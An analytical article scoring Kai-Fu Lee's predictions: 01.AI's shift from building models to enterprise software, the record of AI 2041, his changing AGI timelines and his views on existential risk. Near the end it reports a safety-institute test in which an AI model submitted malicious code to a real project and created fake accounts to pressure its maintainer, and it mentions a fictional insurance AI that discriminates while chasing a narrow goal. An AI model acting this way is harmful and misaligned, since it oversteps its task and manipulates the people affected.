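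At first, 01.AI did well. Its open-weight Yi models topped overseas rankings, and some people called it China's OpenAI. It reached a valuation of more than $1 billion within eight months, according to 虎嗅网's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026). Lee told Osawa and Yang in 2023 that Chinese model companies were in a "qualifying round" to prove that they had the technology. Another funding round of several hundred million dollars followed in August 2024, according to 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026), though both rounds became known through the press rather than company announcements.

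In early December 2024, Lee was still promising to build the fastest and cheapest world-class models. In the conference interview that Sun reported, Lee said 01.AI saved computation by storing earlier results, so a question that took rivals three seconds might take 0.3. Within about two weeks, the company told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that they were moving. KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot* reports that pre-training staff received offers from Alibaba's model division and that the infrastructure team joined Alibaba's cloud unit. Lee denied selling the teams and described a joint laboratory, led by Alibaba, where people who still wanted to work on very large models could do so.

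Lee told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in January 2025, in the interview KrASIA translated, that only technology giants could afford such models and that 01.AI would keep training smaller ones. Later that month DeepSeek, which was not a technology giant, released its reasoning model. By March, 01.AI had stopped training its own models and made DeepSeek its "primary bet", according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*.

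01.AI closed the last public part of its original business in 2026. It announced on August 10 that its open model platform would close, and on September 3 it stopped letting outside users try its models or connect software to them, according to 凤凰网科技's *零一万物：大模型开放平台将逐步停止面向用户提供在线体验等相关服务* (2026).

Lee now compares 01.AI to Palantir, an American company that organizes data for governments and large businesses to use in making decisions. In *对话李开复* (宋, 2026), he likened a language model to a brilliant new graduate who knows nothing about the company. 01.AI's software therefore maps who reports to whom, which data matters and who makes which decisions, and AI agents work from that map. Lee personally sells the software to chief executives. He said he had met more than a hundred in a year, and that 10 to 15 percent of these approaches led to a deal. 01.AI's projects include a Kazakh language model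 and a joint venture that uses AI on chicken farms.

This is business AI, one of the two waves in which Lee rated China weakest in 2018, and that assessment seems to apply to his own company. He told 宋 that the Chinese market was definitely harder to break into than foreign ones, and about half of 01.AI's revenue comes from abroad.

The company's orders and revenue differ greatly. An order is a customer's commitment to buy, and it becomes revenue only as the company does the work.

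| Period | Orders, million yuan | Revenue, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Not given | Just over 100 |
| 2025 | 500 | 250 |
| 2026, to May | More than 1,500 | Not given |

01.AI's 2025 revenue of 250 million yuan, about $35 million, was roughly two and a half times the 2024 figure. But The Decoder reported that Lee expected 100 million yuan in the first quarter. If he got it, the other three quarters averaged only 50 million each. 虎嗅网 estimated that the 1.5 billion yuan of orders might yield 700 to 800 million in revenue over several years. The order total is also a little uncertain, because *零一万物获杭州国资数亿元投资 总部将落地杭州* (赵, 2026) described 1.5 billion as the target for all of 2026, while according to other accounts the company had passed it by May.

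Nearly half of those orders are annual subscriptions, which is unusual for this business in China and a good sign if customers renew. The main risks are that a few large government and corporate clients account for most of the orders, and that customers may be buying Lee's reputation more than the product. In January 2025 he told 36Kr he wanted to avoid one-off projects because they often lose money. By June 2026 he was arguing that AI had made tailoring so cheap that it might be necessary for growth. 01.AI plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027, and the accounts it publishes for the listing should show which view was right.

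The rivals that kept building models have done better so far, at least with investors. 01.AI was one of six startups that the Chinese press called the "six little tigers". Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong. Moonshot was planning to list at a valuation of $30 billion, according to The Next Web, while 虎嗅网 put its value at about 330 billion yuan, or about $46 billion. Either figure is at least 30 times the 01.AI valuation reported in 2023. StepFun is also still building models, and Baichuan moved into medicine.

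None of this proves that Lee should have stayed in pre-training. He told Song that he had asked how much money it would take to come first and how likely that was. A company can also attract investors for years without making a profit. But his claim in March 2025 that only companies with hundreds of millions of users could justify pre-training looks too sweeping, even if it may have been true of 01.AI.

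### Open models and surviving companies

Lee changed his mind about open models in about three months, then partly changed it back. At the December 2024 conference, he said that most companies would do better to work with a model vendor than to adapt an open model. His reasons were that the best closed models performed better, few companies had the skills to fine-tune an open one, and open models were often slow and expensive to run. In March 2025, with DeepSeek's open-weight model at the center of his business, he predicted that open source would prevail and asked whether OpenAI was sustainable. By October 2025 he was saying, "I don't think open source models will win." He expected more applications to use open models but closed models to earn more of the money, much as Apple coexists with Android.

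The December forecast is **partly right**. Closed models have kept their lead in performance, and many companies want expert help, which is what 01.AI sells. But that help now often comes with an open model, a combination Lee underrated. His March forecast that open source would prevail is **too vague to score**, since he gave no date and didn't say whether he meant users, revenue or quality. If he meant that free models would soon put OpenAI out of business, that hasn't happened. Both statements suited what 01.AI was selling when he made them.

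Lee's forecast of which AI companies would survive was more specific. In March 2025 he expected DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to be the only Chinese survivors, but in late 2026 at least four other Chinese companies were still building models. One of them, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It was by far the largest open-weight model to date, and a day after its announcement it ranked third on one independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). 01.AI adapts Zhipu's GLM models for customers, so its business depends partly on a company that Lee left off his list. The forecast is **still open** because it has no deadline, but it looks wrong. The American half, which named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as possible leaders, has done better, though it was much easier to get right.

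Lee has since made a forecast that fits his new business. In November 2026, according to 潮新闻's *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (2026), he predicted that within three years, Silicon Valley's AI application companies would probably be worth more in total than its model makers. This forecast has a deadline of November 2029 and is **still open**. Scoring it will require an agreed way to separate application companies from model makers, since the leading model makers sell applications too.

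## How do "AI 2041" and Lee's view of general AI hold up?

*AI 2041* has held up well on what software can do, and less well on robots and prices. Lee's view of general AI has held up worse. In 2018 he thought it was decades or centuries away, and by 2025 he expected it in about five years. Most of that change reflects better AI, but some comes from a new definition of general AI.

### What the book claims

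*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future* (2021) has ten stories by Chen Qiufan, a science fiction writer who once worked with Lee at Google. Each takes place in 2041 and comes with an essay by Lee. In the introduction, Lee says he began with a "technology map" showing when each technology would mature, how long it would take to gather the data, and how easily companies could turn the technology into products. Chen then invented the characters and plots.

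The introduction lists over 70 innovations that Lee thought had a better than 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041, according to *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures* (Robbins, 2021). If 70 items each have an 80 percent chance, we should expect about 14 misses, so a dozen would not refute him. If the items were independent, the standard deviation would be √(70 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 3.3, and the chance of 20 or more misses would be only about 5 percent. But they aren't independent. If robots stay expensive, the robot cook, waiter and dishwasher will probably all be late, so even 20 misses could be bad luck.

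The list is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because Lee included technologies that "already exist" as well as ones he expected to mature. An item that already worked in 2021 will almost certainly count as a success in 2041, but it will be weak evidence of his foresight.

The 80 percent applies to each technology, so a story that needs five of them has only about a one in three chance of getting all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), again assuming independence. Much of what happens in the stories isn't a forecast. For example, according to tianpan.co's *AI 2041*, a long summary of the book, one story has the United States introduce a universal basic income and repeal it in 2032, and another has COVID still producing dangerous variants in 2041. Lee also doesn't fully stand behind some of his essays. He told The Economic Club of New York that his ideas for replacing money "probably will not work" and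 that he wanted to prompt better ones.

The table separates Lee's forecasts from Chen's plots. "Early" means most of what Lee described for 2041 already exists, and "behind" means progress is slower than his timetable.

| Scenario | Lee's forecast | Chen's plot | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Anyone can forge any digital recording | Blackmailers press a Lagos video maker to fake a politician's confession | Early |
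| AI tutors | AI becomes children's most effective teacher | Orphaned twins in South Korea grow up with cartoon tutors | Tutors early, "most effective" not yet testable |
| Medical AI | AI out-diagnoses all but the best doctors, who mostly approve its decisions | A Shanghai woman hides at home from a pandemic two decades old | Diagnosis early, doctors' new role not yet testable |
| Household robots | Robots do almost all chores | Robots look after the same woman | Behind |
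| Autonomous weapons | Cheap drones find and kill people without human involvement | A grieving physicist sends drones to assassinate world leaders | On course |
| Cheap energy and abundance | Energy costs a fraction of its 2021 price and most goods are nearly free | Australia meets everyone's basic needs and rewards community service | Clean power on course, prices behind, abundance not yet testable |

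### The evidence so far

Deepfakes have arrived fastest. Lee wrote, in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, that people would be able to forge everything digital, including video evidence in court. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing case after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfaked testimony.

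Lee was right about deepfakes but not about the method behind them. He attributed them to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates fake pictures and another tries to detect them. Most of the image generators that became popular in 2022 instead use diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Lee also said in ITU's *2041 envisioned* that upgrading every camera to authenticate what it records would take 20 years. Google's Pixel 10 phone began attaching a signed record of origin to its photos in 2025, but this is still far from covering every camera.

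Conversational AI tutors appeared within about two years of the book. Mind Matters (2021) describes the tutors in Chen's story as personal AI friends that the children design. Lee went further in *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (2021), an essay adapted from the book, and predicted that an AI teacher would notice what makes a student's pupils dilate and adjust the lesson.

How well these tutors teach depends on their design. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with math practice on nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students who could ask the AI for answers did 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI than students who had practiced without it. A version that gave hints largely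 avoided the problem.

Lee expected medical AI to start with radiology and reach general practice later, "one disease at a time". Large language models instead answered questions about nearly every disease at once. In 2025 Microsoft tested a diagnostic system that solved about 85 percent of 304 difficult published cases. Experienced doctors solved about 20 percent, although they had to work without colleagues or reference books. This is a strong result for a forecast with 15 years left, though it doesn't show that AI beats doctors in a clinic.

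Lee told Gardels, in *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, that doctors would start "rubber-stamping" AI's decisions in 20 to 25 years and might become afraid to overrule them. He also expected AI to take over most of radiologists' work by 2041. The demand for radiologists shows that this was still far off in 2025, but it doesn't prove that he will be wrong.

Household robots are behind Lee's forecast. In the book, he described a machine that would take a pile of greasy pots and return them clean, dry and organized. He wrote that all the components "exist now" and would need about a decade of fine-tuning and integration. That is hard to reconcile with what he told the Economic Club in February 2024, when he said that AI with a body was "definitely not trivial" and that "we don't know how to do it". In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, with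 a remote human operator to guide it through chores it hadn't learned. Lee also doubted that people wanted robots to care for them. *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021) recounts Lee's story of a robot in a home for the elderly whose most popular feature was customer service, because the residents wanted someone to talk to.

In 2021, Lee called autonomous weapons a "clear and present danger" and warned that one could serve as a political assassin for $1,000. Parsons reports that Lee expected drones to come first because they are cheap, and thought it was probably too late for a complete ban. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used attack drones that cost a few hundred dollars, and some can stay on target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A person usually still picks the target, so these drones fall only slightly short of the full autonomy Lee described.

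Lee's energy forecasts have a mixed record so far. He expected solar and wind to be the main source of power in much of the developed world by 2041. In 2025 they generated about 30 percent of the European Union's electricity, slightly more than fossil fuels for the first time, according to the think tank Ember. However, electricity is less than a quarter of the energy that Europeans use. Lee also cited a forecast that electricity in the United States would fall to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after heavy investment through 2030, but the average household price rose from about 14 cents in 2021 to about 17 in 2025. Household bills include the cost of the grid, which cheap solar panels don't reduce.

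In *AI 2041*, Lee also forecast an "age of abundance" in which most goods would be very affordable or even free. He wrote in the foreword to the 2024 paperback that we are marching toward that outcome "in the coming decade", which is much bolder than 2041, but he gave no evidence there for the claim.

### What he said about GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In his essay on AI tutors, Lee discussed GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and imagined that by 2041 a "GPT-23" might have read every word ever written and watched every video. He also understood why the approach was powerful, telling Gardels that such models learned from raw text without human labels and kept improving with more data and computing power, though they sometimes produced nonsense.

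Those facts mattered most over the next few years, but Lee didn't draw the obvious conclusion from them. In the same interview he said that "we may never reach a true artificial general intelligence" unless researchers found a way to make AI smarter without just adding data and computing power.

Lee wrote the new foreword in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In it he claimed credit for predicting that thousands of developers would build applications on a successor to GPT-3, which was a good forecast. He conceded that he hadn't known "how explosive it would be". He also said that the walls between domains had come down, which amounts to giving up the main assumption of *AI Superpowers*.

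The foreword traces this change to *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The next year, Lee wrote that no new breakthrough was in sight. Few people saw the paper's full importance at the time, so this is not a serious criticism of him. But it shows that such claims deserve little confidence, because the breakthrough may already have happened.

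In February 2024 Lee told the Economic Club, "I did predict the future", but added that he hadn't seen it coming so fast. He recalled thinking that general AI needed "five or six more huge breakthroughs". The book had said a dozen, and his 2018 essay dozens. His claim to have predicted generative AI is **partly right**. He described the uses well, but he got more than the speed wrong, because he had thought that predicting the next word could not lead to general AI.

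### From centuries to five years

| Date | Lee's position on AGI | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | No known algorithms and no clear engineering route | "Many decades, if not centuries", possibly never |
| 2020 | The same, and AGI is "overhyped" | Many decades |
| 2021 | A dozen more breakthroughs needed | After 2041 |
| 2023 | "By some measures, we've already achieved it" | Already here, or "within grasp" |
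| December 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate is "quite reliable" | About 2030 |
| October 2025 | AI better than 90 percent of people at 90 percent of tasks | About 2030 |

Diana quotes the 2018 statement from *AI Superpowers*, and Lee repeated it almost word for word in Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*. His 2023 remark to TIME is the oddest entry, because he wrote in his foreword that same summer that "we have not yet attained" AGI. AI can't have changed much between the two statements, so Lee must have been using different definitions.

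Sun's headline for the December 2024 forecast was that Lee expected AGI in seven years, or about 2031, but in the transcript Lee endorsed an estimate of around 2030 that he attributed to Epoch AI. He seems to have meant the group's 2024 analysis of whether AI training could keep growing. It concluded that by 2030 companies could probably train a model as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. That is a forecast about computing power, and using it to predict AGI requires a further assumption.

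Lee gave his new definition at a conference in Kazakhstan, according to Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025). It is more practical than requiring AI to do everything people can do, but how hard it is to meet depends on which tasks count. Most people can't read an X-ray or draft a contract, so an AI could beat 90 percent of them at either and still be worse than a competent professional. Folding laundry is a much harder test, because nearly everyone can do it. The best models of 2026 may already qualify if the list is mostly office work and specialist knowledge, but they don't if it includes physical work in proportion to how much of it people do.

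His forecast for 2030 is **still open**, and no one can score it until someone writes the list of tasks. Lee made a more specific forecast in *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), an interview that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell recorded in 2025. He said AI would produce work worthy of a Nobel Prize within three to four years. This is also **still open**. The makers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had already shared the 2024 chemistry prize, so Lee presumably meant discoveries that AI makes largely by itself.

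### Have the missing abilities arrived?

In *AI Superpowers*, and again in his interview with Project Syndicate, Lee listed the abilities that AGI would need and that AI lacked. Judging him against that original list is a fairer way to separate evidence from definition.

- **Working across many domains.** This has arrived. The same model can write code, explain a contract and translate a poem.
- **Understanding natural language.** This has arrived for practical purposes, whatever one thinks about whether the model "really" understands.
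- **Learning from a few examples.** Models can do this within a conversation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, published in 2020, was even called *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. But a model doesn't usually keep what it learns unless someone saves notes for it or trains it again.
- **Planning.** Agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are less reliable on long jobs with unclear instructions.
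- **Common sense.** This is much better than in 2018 but still uneven, and models make mistakes that a child wouldn't, especially with pictures.

Lee also listed creativity and strategic thinking in *AI 2041*. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and that work seems creative.

He also mentioned self-awareness, humor, love and empathy, though as a further step toward emotionally intelligent robots. An AI's performance can't show whether it has most of these traits. Ayers and colleagues (2023) found that health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions as more empathetic than doctors' answers. Lee would reply, as he told ITU, that bots are only "matching patterns" and feel nothing. He may be right, but if so, no test of what AI can do will show that it has empathy.

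Most of Lee's change of mind reflects evidence. In 2018, AI had almost none of the practical abilities on his own list, and by 2026 it had most of them, at least in part. The change of definition matters less, and he didn't invent it to save a failed forecast. He was already complaining in 2021 that it was "narcissistic" to use people as the standard for AI.

Lee's claim that these abilities would take dozens of breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning was **wrong**. The abilities came mainly from the transformer, much more data and computing power, and better training methods. His forecasts that AGI would not arrive by 2041 or within 30 years of 2019 are **still open**, but both look likely to fail, and Lee no longer believes them.

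### Existential risk

In 2018 Lee told readers not to worry about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people and may stop obeying them. In 2020 he said the idea of AGI created "unnecessary fear", and he mocked the idea of driverless cars "waking up" and banding together. His main reason was that nobody knew how to build such a system. He didn't argue that it would be safe if somebody did, so he lost most of his case for not worrying when he brought his AGI forecast forward to about 2030.

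He has partly accepted this. In February 2024 he told the Economic Club that existential threats were among AI's "legitimate problems", then moved on to business because of the audience. He said he would support a pause in AI development if anyone could enforce it, but that nobody could, because chips are harder to track than nuclear material. In October 2025, according to Kabar, he accused the leading companies of racing ahead without properly testing whether their models were safe and controllable. He thought it might take a large crisis to make them more cautious.

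Lee has mostly worried about what people will do with AI, such as designing weapons, spreading false information and manipulating elections. In *AI 2041* he wrote that AI's harms came from "humans who use AI maliciously or carelessly". Robbins objected that the book avoided one of the worst possibilities, a tyrant with total surveillance. By 2025 Lee was also naming that danger, as a society like the one in *1984*.

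The strongest reply is that AI can do harm that nobody asked for. In Chen's first story, an insurance company's AI raises a family's premiums when their daughter becomes interested in a boy from a lower caste, although nobody told it about caste. It had only learned to reduce the company's risk. As Lee's essay explains well, a system that pursues only one goal will damage things its designers forgot to include in that goal.

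The same problem is more serious when AI can act by itself. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, during a test, an AI model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted, and the test ran without the usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that AI is about to escape human control. But it is hard to call this misuse, because the testers weren't trying to attack the project.

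If Lee called it carelessness, almost any accident with AI would also count as human carelessness, including one in which people lost control completely. His 2018 advice not to worry is **too vague to score**, because he never said what would show it was wrong.
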